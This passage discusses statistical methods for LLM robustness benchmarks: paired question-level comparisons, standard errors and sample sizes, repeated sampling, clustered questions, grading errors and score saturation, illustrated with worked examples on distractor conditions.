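All of these methods require more careful statistics than most benchmark papers use. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 32.4% compared models with people. They selected the articles from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, using a keyword search, a language model and then human reviewers. Twenty-nine experts coded the articles. Two reviewers coded each article in a sample of 46, with moderate agreement (0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

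The review recommends reporting the sample size and explaining why it is large enough. It also recommends separately testing any unrelated skill that a task requires, as the condition with irrelevant text does.

Because the three conditions use the same questions, researchers should compare answers question by question. Suppose Model B's scores of 62 and 58 come from 100 questions. With the competing distractor, it loses 10 questions that it got right with irrelevant text and gains 6 that it got wrong. The standard error of the difference is:

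√(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / n) / n = √(16 − 0.16) / 100 = 4.0 points

The 95% interval is therefore 4 ± 7.8 points, so the loss could easily be zero. If we treated the two scores as coming from different questions, the interval would be 4 ± 13.6. For Model A, with 32 questions lost and 2 gained, it is 30 ± 9.8. A hundred questions are enough to show that competing content hurts A more than B, but a reliable test of whether it hurts B at all would take about 780. (That gives an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 4 points.)

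Pairing also lets us cancel out an item's difficulty by subtracting its log-odds in one version from its log-odds in another, as *The Masked Advantage* (2026) points out in comparing the same questions across languages. This works only if the difficulty is the same in both versions. For distractors, that would mean every added sentence is equally tempting, which is unlikely.

Because many models' answers vary by chance, researchers should ask each version of a question several times, as Zhang and colleagues did. Luo and colleagues collected only one answer per condition. Repeated answers don't replace additional questions, because 20 answers to each of 100 questions still cover only 100 questions. When researchers pick out the questions that changed most, they also need to measure the change with fresh answers, as Zhang and colleagues did when checking their figures for worst-tail degradation.

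Questions about the same text aren't fully independent either. Luo and colleagues' 270 questions came from 85 documents, with as many as 17 on one document. If a model misreads that document, it may fail all 17. Paquin and Jain's 14,042 questions cover 57 subjects, and they put the effective sample size closer to 57.

Grading can also introduce errors. On HotpotQA, *The First Drop of Ink* found that string matching marked 36 of 200 answers wrong although their meaning was correct. Such errors mostly cancel out when conditions are compared, unless the added text changes how a model phrases its answers.

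Differences in robustness are hard to see when scores are near the top of the scale. A loss of one unit on the logistic scale lowers a score of 98% to 95%, but lowers a score of 73% to 50%, so a strong model can look robust just because the questions are easy. In Ghaffari and colleagues' study, all three models scored 100% with unrelated records, so the study could not detect small differences in that condition. The only significant drop was 11.1 points, with an interval from 2.8 to 22.2. Those figures are consistent with a sample of about 36 questions.

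In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) cite an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning that they barely separated the best models. Benchmarks can saturate well below 100%, for example when flawed questions cap the score. Very low scores are also a problem, because a score of 4% can barely fall further. The three conditions therefore work best with questions that models get right often but not always.

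Testing the effect of inference takes the most data. If half the questions have direct passages and half have inferential ones, the standard error of the difference between the two losses is twice that of the overall loss, so measuring the difference as precisely would take four times as many questions.
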